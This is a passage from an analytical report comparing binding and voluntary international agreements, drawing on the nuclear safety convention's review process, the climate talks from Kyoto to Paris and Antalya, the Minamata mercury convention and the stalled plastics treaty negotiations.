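Switzerland lost more on legal form than on content. Wanner pointed out that the declaration was in part more specific than the amendment, which is true of its provisions on early releases and regular assessments. He publicly called the outcome a success, but France's regulator considered it a setback because it "does not strengthen the legal obligations of the signatory states". Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* quotes Wanner as saying that the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved", but the Swiss regulator's English text says that it would not have been achieved without the major nuclear countries' consent. The regulator's version is probably more reliable.

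The American and Russian delegates both praised the result. Speaking for the United States, Kang (2015) argued in *Diplomatic Conference on the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that parties could strengthen the convention's guidance immediately without amending it, as they had done in April 2014. For Russia, Berdennikov (2015) listed the preserved "integrity" of the convention among the main outcomes in *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov, head of the Russian delegation*. In *Statement by Ambassador Mitsuru Kitano at the Diplomatic Conference*, Japan's ambassador also described that integrity as a precondition for the review process. The argument has some force, because a review that depends on governments answering one another's questions works badly if many of them resent the rules.

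### Reports and upgrades since 2015

The parties gave the declaration a follow-up procedure, which is unusual for a non-binding text. They decided that their national reports should cover its principles, starting with the next review. A government could ignore the principles without breaking the law, but it still had a legal duty to submit a report, and other parties could ask it about the principles.

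At the first such review, in 2017, a majority of parties said their national requirements already reflected the principles or would do so once they started a nuclear programme. A few reported technical problems or a lack of guidance on existing plants (Jammal (2017), in *Report of the President of the Review Meeting*). Germany proposed writing the declaration into the convention's reporting guidelines. The parties disagreed about how far later meetings should discuss the principles, and reached consensus only after three break-out sessions and a proposal for a small working group. By 2023, all but one of the countries operating plants covered the principles in their reports, and the remaining country explained its position in person (IAEA's *Summary Report* (2023)).

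General participation in the reviews has weakened.

| Review meeting | Parties | Attended | Sent no report | Asked no written questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 80 | 77 | 1 | 21 |
| 2023 | 91 | 81 | 8 | 30 |
| 2026 | 98 | 87 | 13 | 33 |

None of the countries that sent no report operates a nuclear power plant, so the missing reports matter less than they seem to. The convention has been gaining members that have little to report. However, China submitted its 2026 report late, and the parties noted in 2023 that some answers had come "without technical substance". Transparency has improved. All the national reports became public for the first time after the 2017 meeting, according to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention*.

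It is much harder to show that the declaration changed any reactor. The IAEA's commission on safety standards found that the agency's requirements already reflected the declaration's technical elements. Upgrades to American reactors were under way before the conference, and most of the major work was due by the end of 2016. These upgrades may have gone no further than the NRC would have required anyway.

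The EU is the natural comparison because the Swiss regulator considered the declaration's principles similar to rules already in force there. The difference is that the European Commission can take a government to court for breaching a directive. The French regulator now tries to bring second-generation reactors "as far as possible" up to the safety level of new ones, which is close to what Switzerland wanted everywhere. But the French programme of bunkers and emergency cooling also began before the directive. National regulators seem to have made the important decisions in the first years after Fukushima, and neither the directive nor the declaration has had a clearly separate effect.

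A better test would compare upgrades at reactors of similar age inside and outside the EU. The review meetings do not provide the data for this comparison, because they count good practices and challenges instead of changes to plants. Hibbs thinks the convention may well have raised standards but that nobody can quantify its success.

Peer review has therefore only partly replaced legal force. It got the countries with reactors to account for themselves on a text they had refused to make binding. But criticism is the convention's only sanction, and because the summary report is agreed by consensus, the state under criticism has a say in how it is worded. This has become a problem since Russia seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. In 2023 a group of states regretted that the summary report, though it had a heading on Ukraine, did not accurately reflect important discussions (EEAS's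 *Joint Like-Minded Statement at the Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting* (2023)). In April 2026 Britain protested that Russia was trying to report on the plant as its own, and said this risked "undermining the integrity of the entire peer review process" (UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026)). The 2026 summary, which needed Russia's agreement, says that "one Contracting Party" had lost control of an installation "as a result of armed conflict", without naming the country. A footnote names the plant, but the parties' conflicting statements about it are in a separate report by the meeting's president.

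## Climate agreements from Kyoto to Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding targets for developed countries' greenhouse gas emissions. The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires every party to set an emissions target and report on it, but not to meet it. The move from Kyoto to Paris is probably the best-known precedent for governments that want voluntary commitments in other fields.

### The negotiating blocs

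Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992. Its nearly 200 parties meet every year at a Conference of the Parties (COP), where most bargain in groups.

| Bloc | Members | Position on targets |
|---|---|---|
| JUSSCANNZ, in the 1990s | Japan, the United States, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Norway and New Zealand (the name comes from their initials) | Flexible targets, with a role for developing countries |
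| Umbrella Group, since Kyoto | Most of JUSSCANNZ without Switzerland, plus others such as Iceland and Ukraine | Emissions trading and national discretion |
| Like-Minded Developing Countries, since 2012 | China, India, Saudi Arabia and about 20 others | Firm duties for developed countries, freedom for developing ones |
| Arab Group | 22 states, with Saudi Arabia the most active | No wording aimed at fossil fuels; help for oil exporters |
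| EU | Its member states | Binding targets |
| Alliance of Small Island States | About 40 island and coastal states | Binding targets and deep cuts |

The Umbrella Group comes closest to a coalition for voluntary commitments, but it is loose, and Norway has often sided with the EU. China and India have mostly objected to obligations for themselves. They cite the convention's principle that developed countries should take the lead, and De Pryck, Viola and colleagues think China's attachment to this principle is partly moral (*Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, 2025). Saudi Arabia has wanted as little agreement as possible. These aims differ, but they all worked against a treaty with binding targets for everyone.

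### Kyoto's targets and the US Senate

Before the Kyoto conference, the island states proposed that developed countries cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2005, and the EU proposed a 15% cut in the main gases by 2010. The United States offered only to return to 1990 levels. The result was much closer to the American offer. Developed countries promised to cut their average emissions in 2008–2012 to at least 5% below 1990 levels. The EU's target was an 8% cut and the American target was a 7% cut, while Australia could increase its emissions by 8%. Developing countries had no targets.

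Kyoto's targets were binding, but governments had largely chosen their own. De Pryck and colleagues quote an earlier study's view that the targets reflected "what countries were willing to put forward at the time". In that respect, Kyoto was more like Paris than its legal form suggests.

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that bound developed countries but not developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had no legal force, but the United States can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two thirds of the Senate. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

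Opposition from its own legislature can help a government in international negotiations, even though it weakens the government at home. Unlike the Russian delegate's claim about instructions at the autonomous weapons talks, the US Senate's 95 to 0 vote was public, so for the next two decades American negotiators could credibly say that binding targets would keep their country out of an agreement.

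The protocol survived without the United States, but only after concessions to Russia. It could enter into force only when the developed countries that had ratified it accounted for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36% and Russia about 17%, so after the American exit the others could reach only about 47% without Russia, which could therefore block the protocol. In 2001 Russia won a larger allowance for carbon absorbed by its forests, and in 2004 it won EU support for joining the World Trade Organization. It ratified later that year, and the protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

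According to De Pryck and colleagues, Kyoto achieved its overall goal on paper, but few countries, mainly in the EU, fulfilled their obligations. The second claim is a little harsh, since governments could legally comply by buying emission credits from abroad. But the collapse of Soviet-era industry had cut emissions in Russia and Ukraine far below their targets before the protocol existed, so the total overstates the protocol's effect.

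Kyoto also had a penalty. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%. Canada gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011, when it was clearly going to miss its target, and left before the first period ended. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but refused targets for the second period. Such a penalty works only on states that remain parties and accept new targets.

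### The Copenhagen Accord

Governments met in Copenhagen in December 2009 to agree on what would follow Kyoto's first commitment period. On the last day, the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the core of a short text, the Copenhagen Accord, without the EU present. Under the accord, each developed country would write its own emissions target for 2020 into an annex, and developing countries would list the actions they planned. Developed countries also promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing ones by 2020.

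Several governments, including Bolivia, Venezuela and Sudan, objected to the content of the Copenhagen Accord and to the way a few leaders had written it, so the conference only "took note" of it. Even so, more than 140 countries associated themselves with the accord, including all the largest emitters. The voluntary model therefore already had their support when the conference brought the pledges into the formal process a year later in Cancún, over Bolivia's protest.

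Developed countries missed the $100 billion goal in 2020 and 2021. De Pryck and colleagues think this increased distrust, and the missed goal is a fair argument against relying on voluntary promises of money.

### How Paris made procedure binding

In 2011 governments agreed to negotiate "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force" by 2015. The EU and the island states wanted a treaty and India resisted, but the last phrase allowed both sides to accept the mandate. Negotiators on autonomous weapons used the word "instrument" in the same way.

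In 2014, New Zealand, a member of the Umbrella Group, proposed a way to combine the two positions. Each country would be legally required to submit a target, but the target itself would not be binding. The chief American negotiator, Todd Stern, publicly welcomed the idea, and the Paris Agreement broadly follows it.

| | Kyoto, 1997 | Copenhagen, 2009 | Paris, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Treaty | No legal force | Treaty |
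| Who has targets | Developed countries | Developed countries, with listed actions for developing ones | All parties |
| Duty to meet the target | Yes | No | No |
| Duty to report | Yes | No new legal duty | Yes |
| If a party misses its target | Shortfall plus 30% added to the next period | Nothing | Nothing |

Each party to the Paris Agreement must submit a new target every five years, take domestic measures "with the aim of achieving" it, and report on its emissions and progress. Experts review the reports. A committee helps parties comply, but the agreement requires it to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". The AI companies' Seoul commitments work similarly but are not legally binding.

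The Paris Agreement's design suited the United States because it let President Obama accept the agreement without a Senate vote, which he did in September 2016. When the Senate approved the 1992 convention, its Foreign Relations Committee recorded that any later agreement on targets and timetables would have to come back to the Senate. Obama's lawyers reasoned that the new duties to plan and report merely built on the convention.

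That plan nearly failed on the last afternoon. The final draft of Article 4.4 said that developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide targets for absolute emissions cuts, but that developing countries "should" enhance their efforts. American lawyers noticed the stronger verb, and Secretary of State John Kerry told the French hosts that the United States could not join on those terms. After a long delay, a secretariat official read out the change to "should" in a list of technical corrections. The French foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, quickly declared the agreement adopted. Nicaragua, which had wanted to speak first, could object only afterwards.

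American officials described "shall" as a mistake, since earlier drafts had said "should". Whether or not this was true, it meant negotiators could change the word without reopening the text. The change made little difference in substance. Article 4.2 already required every party to have a target, and even with "shall", Article 4.4 would have governed what kind of target developed countries set, not whether they met it. But a legal duty to adopt absolute cuts was close enough to the commitments the Senate had reserved the right to approve that opponents could have challenged Obama's acceptance.

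### Saudi Arabia's tactics

No government's conduct in these talks has been studied more than Saudi Arabia's. Oil and gas provide half of its GDP and 70% of its export income. Depledge, De Pryck and Roberts (2023) argue in *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* that, unlike most countries, Saudi Arabia considers obstruction, rather than engagement, its best strategy.

The oil exporters' most lasting success came before the first COP in 1995, when Saudi Arabia and its OPEC allies refused to accept any rule for majority voting on substantive decisions. Governments have never settled the matter, so they still take almost all such decisions by consensus. According to Depledge and colleagues, two or three countries can in practice block a text.

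Saudi delegates have also used procedure to cause delay. They object that meetings run late or overlap, that translations are missing, or that a topic is not on the agenda. In Glasgow in 2021 they argued that the conference could not discuss its main decision because it was not on the agenda. Late and overlapping meetings are difficult for small delegations, so these complaints can win sympathy among developing countries.

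A third tactic is to demand compensation. Since the 1990s, Saudi Arabia has argued that oil exporters should receive help for revenue they lose because of climate policy, an issue known in the talks as "response measures". Its delegates have insisted that help for countries facing floods and rising seas advance only in parallel with this demand. Donors refuse to compensate oil exporters, which delays help for the vulnerable countries. Depledge and colleagues cite a study that ranks response measures as the fourth most discussed substantive issue in the talks, ahead of adaptation and science.

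In the Paris negotiations, Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters also lobbied against any long-term goal that contained the word "carbon". Depledge and colleagues attribute the absence of "net zero" from the agreement to Saudi blocking. The treaty instead calls for a "balance" between emissions and removals, which means much the same. Oil exporters have also resisted production limits in the plastics talks.

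It is hard to say how much this weakened the agreements. Morten Flisnes counted 45 acts of Saudi obstruction in open meetings between 2012 and 2018, but Depledge and colleagues give no comparable count for other delegations. De Pryck and colleagues judge that most major emitters have taken positions that could qualify as obstructive, and some of them benefit when Saudi Arabia takes the blame.

The clearest case of a few countries blocking text that most supported dates from 1996, when governments were discussing a paragraph that called a report by the UN's climate science panel a basis for urgent action. The exasperated chair asked for a show of hands. More than 100 countries supported the paragraph and 11, mostly OPEC members, opposed it, but it was still dropped. The show of hands indicates roughly how a vote would have gone, which the record doesn't show for most other cases.

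### Coverage, pledges and policies

Paris did better than Kyoto on participation. The countries with targets in Kyoto's first period produced roughly a quarter of the world's emissions, and those in the second less than 15%. A 5% cut by countries with a quarter of emissions lowers the global total by little more than 1%. By 2025 only Iran, Libya and Yemen had never joined the Paris Agreement. Even without the United States, its members produce between 85% and 90% of global emissions.

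The number of states in a climate agreement is a poor guide to how ambitious its commitments are. Every year, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates how much the world will warm by 2100 if governments keep their pledges, and how much if they only continue their current policies. *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gives the 2024 and 2025 estimates, and Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives those for 2026.

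| UNEP report | Warming if governments meet their pledges | Warming on current policies |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.6–2.8°C | 3.1°C |
| 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |

The parties to the Paris Agreement aim to keep warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Fully delivering the latest pledges would cut emissions by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035, but the path with the smallest overshoot of 1.5°C would require a 45% cut. UNEP puts the shortfall in 2035 at 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (summary reproduced in Desdemona Despair, *UN Emissions Gap Report*, 2026). Emissions in 2025 totalled 58.4 billion tonnes.

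The gap between projected warming under pledges and under current policies narrowed from 0.3–0.5°C in 2025 to 0.2°C in 2026 because UNEP replaced the American pledge with projections of current American policy after the United States left. Without that change, there was little overall progress. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026) attributes the worse outlook for pledges partly to upward revisions of past emissions.

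Projections of warming have nevertheless improved since 2015. The UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, said in Antalya that the Paris Agreement had helped to lower expected warming from almost 5°C to 2.6°C, according to National Herald's *COP31 deadlock renews calls to reform UN climate summit decision-making*. A UNEP release reproduced in Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* gives a lower starting point of 3–3.5°C. The improvement is therefore probably nearer 0.5–1°C than 2.4°C. Not all of it is due to the agreement, since solar and wind power have spread faster than even the most optimistic forecasts.

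Governments have not fully met the binding requirement to submit targets either. Their 2035 targets were due by February 2025, but by the end of that September only 60 of 193 parties had submitted or announced one, according to Health Policy Watch. In its 2026 report, UNEP counted new pledges from only about two thirds of countries. Submitting a target is far easier than meeting one, but there is no penalty for failing to do either.

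### Would a binding agreement have had fewer members?

Defenders of the Paris design argue that binding targets would have kept the largest emitters out. For the United States this is almost certainly right, because a climate treaty with binding targets had no prospect of winning 67 votes in the Senate. China and India had refused such targets since the 1990s, and Canada, Japan and Russia had already abandoned theirs. The Paris Agreement also entered into force less than a year after its adoption, while the Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years.

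The defence explains what happened next less well. President Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave, and the exit took effect in November 2020. President Biden rejoined in February 2021, and a second exit took effect in January 2026, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. The United States was a party for almost nine years, and for about half of that time its president meant to leave. Making the targets non-binding had not removed the fear of harm to the American economy, which De Pryck and colleagues point out was the stated reason for rejecting both treaties.

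If a president joins an agreement without the Senate, a later president can leave it the same way. However, American presidents have also withdrawn from treaties that the Senate approved, so Senate approval might not have kept the United States in the Paris Agreement. In January 2026 President Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 convention, which the Senate had approved. Lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rejoin it without a new vote.

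The alternative was probably a binding treaty among the EU, the island states and a few others. It might have required more of its members, but most of them, especially the EU, were already willing to act. It would have done nothing about China, whose emissions are the world's largest. The case for the Paris design seems stronger than the case against it, mainly because it included China, India and other countries that had no targets under Kyoto. The concession on Article 4.4 now looks like a poor bargain, but it did very little harm.

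### Antalya, November 2026

At COP30 in 2025, 87 countries wanted the final decision to endorse a roadmap for moving away from fossil fuels, according to The Nation's *The “Petroleum Mafia” Takes On COP31*. Saudi Arabia and Russia led a handful of oil producers in refusing. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) records that Brazil, which held the presidency, promised to draw up a roadmap on its own authority. Following such a roadmap is voluntary.

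The same dispute divided COP31, which ended in Antalya on 22 November 2026, two days late. The United States did not attend, for the second year running. Turkey and Australia, which shared the presidency, proposed an "Antalya Pact" on electricity, carbon capture and money for adaptation. It mentioned the 2023 agreement on "transitioning away from fossil fuels" only indirectly. Nearly 40 countries objected, including the EU, Britain, Canada, Norway, Panama and the Marshall Islands, according to Global Voices' *COP 31 was a flop* (2026). The conference adopted 36 other items but not the pact.

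Accounts of who was responsible conflict:

- Ireland's climate minister, Darragh O'Brien, who spoke for the EU, said that oil states had "hijacked" the summit (Prothom Alo's *COP31 fails to agree climate deal in chaotic finale*).
- Sources in the presidency said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade (Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*).
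- Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU. They write for Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, and rely on unnamed sources. They count more than 100 developing countries that did not support the roadmap.

All three accounts could be partly true. The EU publicly objected to the missing reference to fossil fuels, but a government can reject a text for several reasons and announce only the most popular one.

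Some developing countries also told the presidency they would block any decision that included voluntary initiatives, according to Chatterjee and Kung. One negotiator suggested a separate declaration by the presidency instead. These countries probably feared that a roadmap in a decision everyone adopted would become a standard for judging them. The United States has made a similar objection to UN discussions of AI.

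Supporters of a stronger climate text refused a weak pact in Antalya, although supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty had accepted a weak mandate in Geneva the day before. Hovi and Sprinz's work suggests the most likely explanation, which is that the Paris Agreement and the 2023 text remain in place even if a COP fails to adopt a new one, while the weapons talks had no comparable text.

Some governments are now working outside the COPs. Many of the countries that wanted the roadmap met in Santa Marta, Colombia, in April 2026 to start writing one themselves. Global Voices reports that 30 developing countries support a treaty to phase out fossil fuels. Neither group includes Saudi Arabia or Russia.

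Others want to change the decision rule. The convention allows three quarters of the parties voting to adopt an amendment as a last resort, although Australia's Chris Bowen, who led the Antalya negotiations, complained that it takes consensus to abandon consensus. Papua New Guinea and Mexico have proposed an amendment that would permit voting, but governments put it on hold on the first day in Antalya, according to *The COP we need* (Goodfellow, 2026). Even if adopted, it would need ratification by three quarters of the parties.

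Depledge and colleagues favour a seven-eighths majority, which would have overridden the 11 objectors in 1996 but not the nearly 40 in 2026. Panama went further and asked the presidency to open a path to decisions by simple majority. Under that rule, the Antalya Pact might well have passed despite Panama's objection, because many developing countries were willing to adopt it.

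## Mercury and plastics

Governments decided to negotiate a treaty on mercury in 2009 and one on plastic pollution in 2022, both under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). In each case a group of states that included the United States resisted binding controls. The mercury coalition broke up when the United States changed its position, and negotiators had a treaty text within four years. The plastics talks have lasted about as long without producing a text.

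### The voluntary coalition on mercury

Mercury is a poisonous metal that travels around the world on the wind and builds up in fish. *Splitting the South* (Stokes, Giang and Selin, 2016) cites UNEP estimates that small-scale gold mining causes about 37% of human-caused mercury emissions and burning fossil fuels about 25%, though the mining figure is very uncertain.

In February 2003 Norway and Switzerland proposed negotiating a binding instrument on mercury in UNEP's 58-member Governing Council. The EU, the African Group and some Latin American countries supported them. *From Arctic Science to International Law* (Platjouw, Steindal and Borch, 2018) explains that Norway went straight to UNEP because the United States, Canada and Russia favoured voluntary action and might have slowed the proposal in the Arctic Council.

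The Bush administration opposed a mercury treaty and specific deadlines or goals. In 2005 it proposed partnerships in which governments, industries and environmental groups would share information about mercury-free technology and health advice on contaminated fish, according to the Los Angeles Times (2005). The EU wanted a treaty and an end to mercury exports by 2011, but its proposal had little support from rich or poor countries at the time. Many developing countries had argued in 2003 that voluntary measures were enough and that they knew too little about mercury to regulate it.

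The coalition had shrunk by the end of the decade. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–20 February 2009* (2009) names the United States, Argentina, China, India and Mexico as the long-standing opponents of a treaty, with Australia and Canada "taking a more reserved position". The Bulletin lists most Latin American countries as strong supporters, while Stokes and colleagues describe the region's negotiating group as reluctant. Both accounts could be right, since Argentina and Mexico belonged to that group. African governments had moved towards the EU because they saw a treaty as a way to get money and technical help, including for reducing mercury use in gold mining.

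China and India had the most to lose because they were the two largest mercury emitters and their coal use was growing fast. Their delegates questioned the science, asked for more baseline data and said the technology to cut emissions was not feasible. China also argued that a separate treaty would take too long to negotiate.

In 2007 the two sides agreed on a "two-track" approach, in which UNEP would strengthen the voluntary partnerships while a working group studied voluntary and binding options. In October 2008 the working group sent the Council one binding option and three voluntary ones. According to Stokes and colleagues, the coalition had by then delayed global regulation for almost a decade.

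### Nairobi, February 2009

On 16 February 2009, less than four weeks after President Obama took office, the American delegate Daniel Reifsnyder told the Governing Council in Nairobi that others had called for negotiations on mercury and that "the United States now joins that call" (JURIST's *Obama administration proposes binding international mercury treaty* (2009)). Most delegates had expected some change, but according to the Bulletin the lack of reservations astonished them.

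The other opponents had relied on the Americans to do what the Bulletin calls "the unpleasant work" of saying no. Australia, Canada, Argentina and Mexico quickly accepted a treaty. China and India, with support from Indonesia and Pakistan, kept arguing that a binding instrument was unnecessary, then bargained over the terms in a session that lasted through Wednesday night.

China had wanted to postpone any decision on negotiations until 2013, but settled for a first session in 2010 instead of 2009. India wanted the treaty to cover only intentional emissions, which would have left out coal, because power plants release mercury as an unwanted by-product. Switzerland replied that these emissions were intentional, since everyone knew that burning coal released mercury. The delegates settled on "anthropogenic" emissions, meaning all those caused by people, so coal stayed in. The mandate also allowed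 the treaty to include "both binding and voluntary approaches" and required negotiators to consider flexibility.

Governments with weaker reasons to resist gave way first and apparently asked for little. The two that burned the most coal held out for a few days and won concessions on timing and wording in return for their consent. Andresen, Rosendal and Skjærseth (2012), in *Why Negotiate a Legally Binding Mercury Convention?*, reach a similar conclusion, that the American change made opposition politically harder for everyone else. The United States had this effect because it had been giving the others political cover, not because of its own emissions, which were smaller than China's or India's.

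### Why the American position changed

The change of president is the obvious cause. *Treaty Poised to Cut Toxic Mercury Pollution* (Global Issues, 2013) reports that Obama had already urged the government to negotiate a binding mercury standard when he was a senator. Other explanations account better for later events.

Global Issues reports that strict US standards for mercury from power plants made the treaty easier for Washington to adopt. But the government announced those standards in late 2011, almost three years after Nairobi, so they cannot explain why the United States dropped its opposition to a treaty at that meeting. They do help to explain why it asked for "clear obligations" on air emissions at the final session in January 2013, because a government whose power plants already face strict rules loses little when a treaty imposes similar rules elsewhere.

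UNEP's scientific work had also improved, and in December 2008 it finished a global inventory of mercury emissions. Platjouw and colleagues think the political turnaround in Washington probably influenced the American decision more than the additional science did. This seems right, because delegates had most of the same evidence in October 2008 and still could not choose between a treaty and voluntary measures.

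There is little sign that governments gave up on the voluntary partnerships because the partnerships had failed. UNEP's Global Mercury Partnership got its overall framework only after the 2007 meeting, so it had barely started work. In their 2009 decision, governments asked UNEP to keep supporting it during the negotiations.

Money was the most important issue at the end of the mercury negotiations. China and India insisted that any duty to comply depended on financial help and technology transfer. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 January 2013* (2013) describes the package that closed the deal early on the last Saturday. Developing countries got a separate programme for technical assistance, as well as funding through the Global Environment Facility, an existing international fund. Governments also accepted a committee to oversee implementation and compliance. Two earlier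 treaties on chemicals had called for such committees, but their parties had never managed to set them up.

### China leaves India, and what the treaty conceded

China and India were allies for the first four of the five sessions of the mercury negotiations. In 2012 they made a joint submission opposing mandatory emission cuts and a requirement to use the best available technology at existing plants. At the fifth session, China accepted mandatory controls for new plants and timelines for existing ones, as long as governments could choose the measures. India continued to resist without its main partner, but the talks still concluded.

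Stokes and colleagues attribute the split to differences in domestic regulation, development needs and scientific capacity. By then China had mercury standards that it described as equivalent to Germany's. Rosendal, Andresen and colleagues report in *Mercury pollution in China* that the Chinese authorities had earlier not considered mercury a significant environmental problem, and that research helped to change their minds. The coalition dissolved in two stages four years apart. An American election set off the first, and China's change of policy seems to have caused the second.

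Governments adopted the Minamata Convention on Mercury in Japan on 10 October 2013. It bans new mercury mines and phases out existing ones, but many of its other duties leave parties a lot of choice.

| Subject | What parties must do | How much choice they have |
|---|---|---|
| New coal plants and other large sources | Use the best available techniques within five years | Emission thresholds left for a later amendment |
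| Existing large sources | Take at least one of five kinds of measure within ten years | One of the five is "alternative measures" |
| Listed products, such as some lamps and thermometers | Phase them out by 2020 | Two five-year exemptions on request |
| Dental fillings containing mercury | Phase them down | Parties pick from a list of steps |
| Vaccines with a mercury preservative | Nothing | Excluded |

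Under the article on air emissions, parties should "control, and where feasible, reduce" them. The article has no numerical target and leaves out oil, gas, iron and steel plants. Stokes and colleagues attribute its weakness partly to India and other hesitant governments, including China before it changed its position. In Raustiala's terms, the coalition that had favoured voluntary commitments lost on the treaty's form but regained much of what it wanted in the substance.

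Several negotiators who had wanted stricter rules told Stokes and colleagues that the compromises were necessary to bring in the main emitters, and that parties could tighten the rules later. The convention allows amendments, though a party may declare that changes to the annexes bind it only if it ratifies them. Parties have since agreed to phase out more kinds of lamps, which gives the negotiators' argument some support, but products were always the easier part. *A new treaty on global mercury* (2013), a post on the law blog Legal Planet, called the treaty "not much, but better than nothing" in its title.

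The United States signed the convention and formally accepted it on the same day, 6 November 2013, without a Senate vote. India did not attend the adoption conference and signed only in late 2014, after a change of government. The convention took effect in August 2017, creating the first legal duties nearly fifteen years after the first proposal.

### The plastics mandate

In March 2022 the UN Environment Assembly, which had replaced the Governing Council, adopted a resolution to develop a binding instrument on plastic pollution. The instrument was to take a comprehensive approach to "the full life cycle of plastic, including its production, design, and disposal" (EIN Presswire's *Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee on Plastic Pollution*). The planned timetable was two years.

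This mandate settled whether to have a treaty at all, the question that had held up mercury negotiations for six years. But it was vaguer about content than the 2009 mercury decision, which required negotiators to include provisions on supply, demand, trade, emissions, waste and compliance. India had also already lost the argument about coal by then. The plastics resolution mentioned production but did not specify whether the treaty should limit it, and delegates have argued about this ever since.

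Two loose groups formed. The High Ambition Coalition wants binding provisions to restrain and reduce the production of plastic polymers. An opposing group of mostly oil- and plastic-producing states, often called the Like-Minded Group, wants the treaty to deal with waste and leave most measures to each government. Saudi Arabia has been its most active member. The United States is not formally a member but has shared much of its position. At the second session, in Paris in 2023, the United States, Saudi Arabia, China and India all wanted countries to set their own commitments, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change, according to IISD, which publishes the Bulletin.

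The Like-Minded Group accepts a legally binding treaty, provided that the treaty leaves the important decisions to each party. A government could therefore comply without reducing its country's plastic production.

### Three days on a voting rule

The Paris session was supposed to start on the content of the treaty, but delegates did not reach it until the third evening because they were arguing about draft rule 38.1. The rule requires members to make every effort to reach consensus, but if all efforts fail, they can decide "as a last resort" by two thirds of those present and voting (Down To Earth's *Plastic-free planet*).

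The rule came from the mercury talks, according to Down To Earth's *Slow progress on treaty to end global plastic pollution*. India wanted to suspend it by putting it in square brackets. Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Iran also challenged it, as Renewable Matter reported, and so did Russia and China. To resolve the dispute, Brazil then proposed a statement recording that members interpreted the rule differently. Two years later, at the Geneva session, the chair reminded delegates that the rule was still in brackets.

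In the same week the committee held two secret ballots to choose its officers, and Russia failed to win one of the Eastern European seats (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 May* (2023)). The objectors were therefore willing to accept majority voting on officers but not on the treaty.

The objectors probably gained less from the delay than from the brackets, which suspended the voting rule. Negotiators who know that a vote is possible have a reason to compromise before they are outvoted. While the rule is suspended, Saudi Arabia and its partners can refuse a limit on production for as long as they like, and the other countries cannot outvote them without first winning a procedural argument. The mercury negotiators reached consensus and never had to use the rule, but in 2013 an isolated India could not have been sure that there would be no vote.

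### Busan and Geneva

The fifth session, in Busan, South Korea, in late 2024, was meant to be the last. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 5–15 August 2025* (2025) recounts that delegates there could not agree on whether production and harmful chemicals were within their mandate, or whether measures should be mandatory or voluntary, global or national. They left with a text by the chair, Luis Vayas of Ecuador, as the basis for another meeting.

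That meeting, held in Geneva in August 2025, included 183 states. The whole text was in brackets, and many delegations found parts of it "difficult to decipher". Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, asked to discuss the article on production informally instead of in a contact group, the kind of working group that drafts treaty text. At the chair's request, Saudi Arabia also facilitated the informal talks on the treaty's scope, where some delegations wanted a list of exclusions.

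| Date | Text | What it did about production |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | UN mandate | Mentioned production as part of the life cycle |
| December 2024 | Chair's text from Busan | Had an article on supply or "sustainable production", all in brackets |
| 13 August 2025 | Chair's new text in Geneva | Dropped that article |
| Late 2026 | New chair's "aid to negotiations" | Offers wording to exclude production, or only its level, from the treaty |

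Many delegates called the chair's text of 13 August "completely unacceptable", according to IISD. He produced another text two days later, but Agence Europe's *Resumption of negotiations for a 'plastic pollution treaty' ended in another failure* (2025) reported that it did not satisfy the nearly 100 states that had signed a declaration in Nice that June calling for an ambitious treaty. The session ended with no agreed document.

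Supporters of strict rules on plastics could refuse a poor text because the negotiating committee could meet again. The governments that later accepted a weak mandate on autonomous weapons did so when the existing mandate was about to expire. Neither group had an earlier treaty on its subject to fall back on. Refusing delayed an agreement on plastics and let production keep growing.

Finance made a plastics treaty harder to agree. Some delegations proposed a new category of "parties with a capacity" to pay, which could include developing countries that profit from making plastic. In the mercury talks, the prospect of funding had drawn African countries towards a treaty. Asking some developing countries to pay gives them a new reason to resist a plastics treaty.

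### The new chair's text, 2026

Vayas resigned in late 2025, and on 7 February 2026 governments elected Julio Cordano, a Chilean diplomat, to replace him (Chemical Processing, *Countries Elect New Chair for Global Plastics Treaty Talks*, 2026). Since then heads of delegation have met informally, including in Nairobi in the summer and in Bangkok in late September. Organisers kept observers and journalists out of the Bangkok talks (News, *Bangkok talks seek to bridge divisions over global plastics treaty*, 2026).

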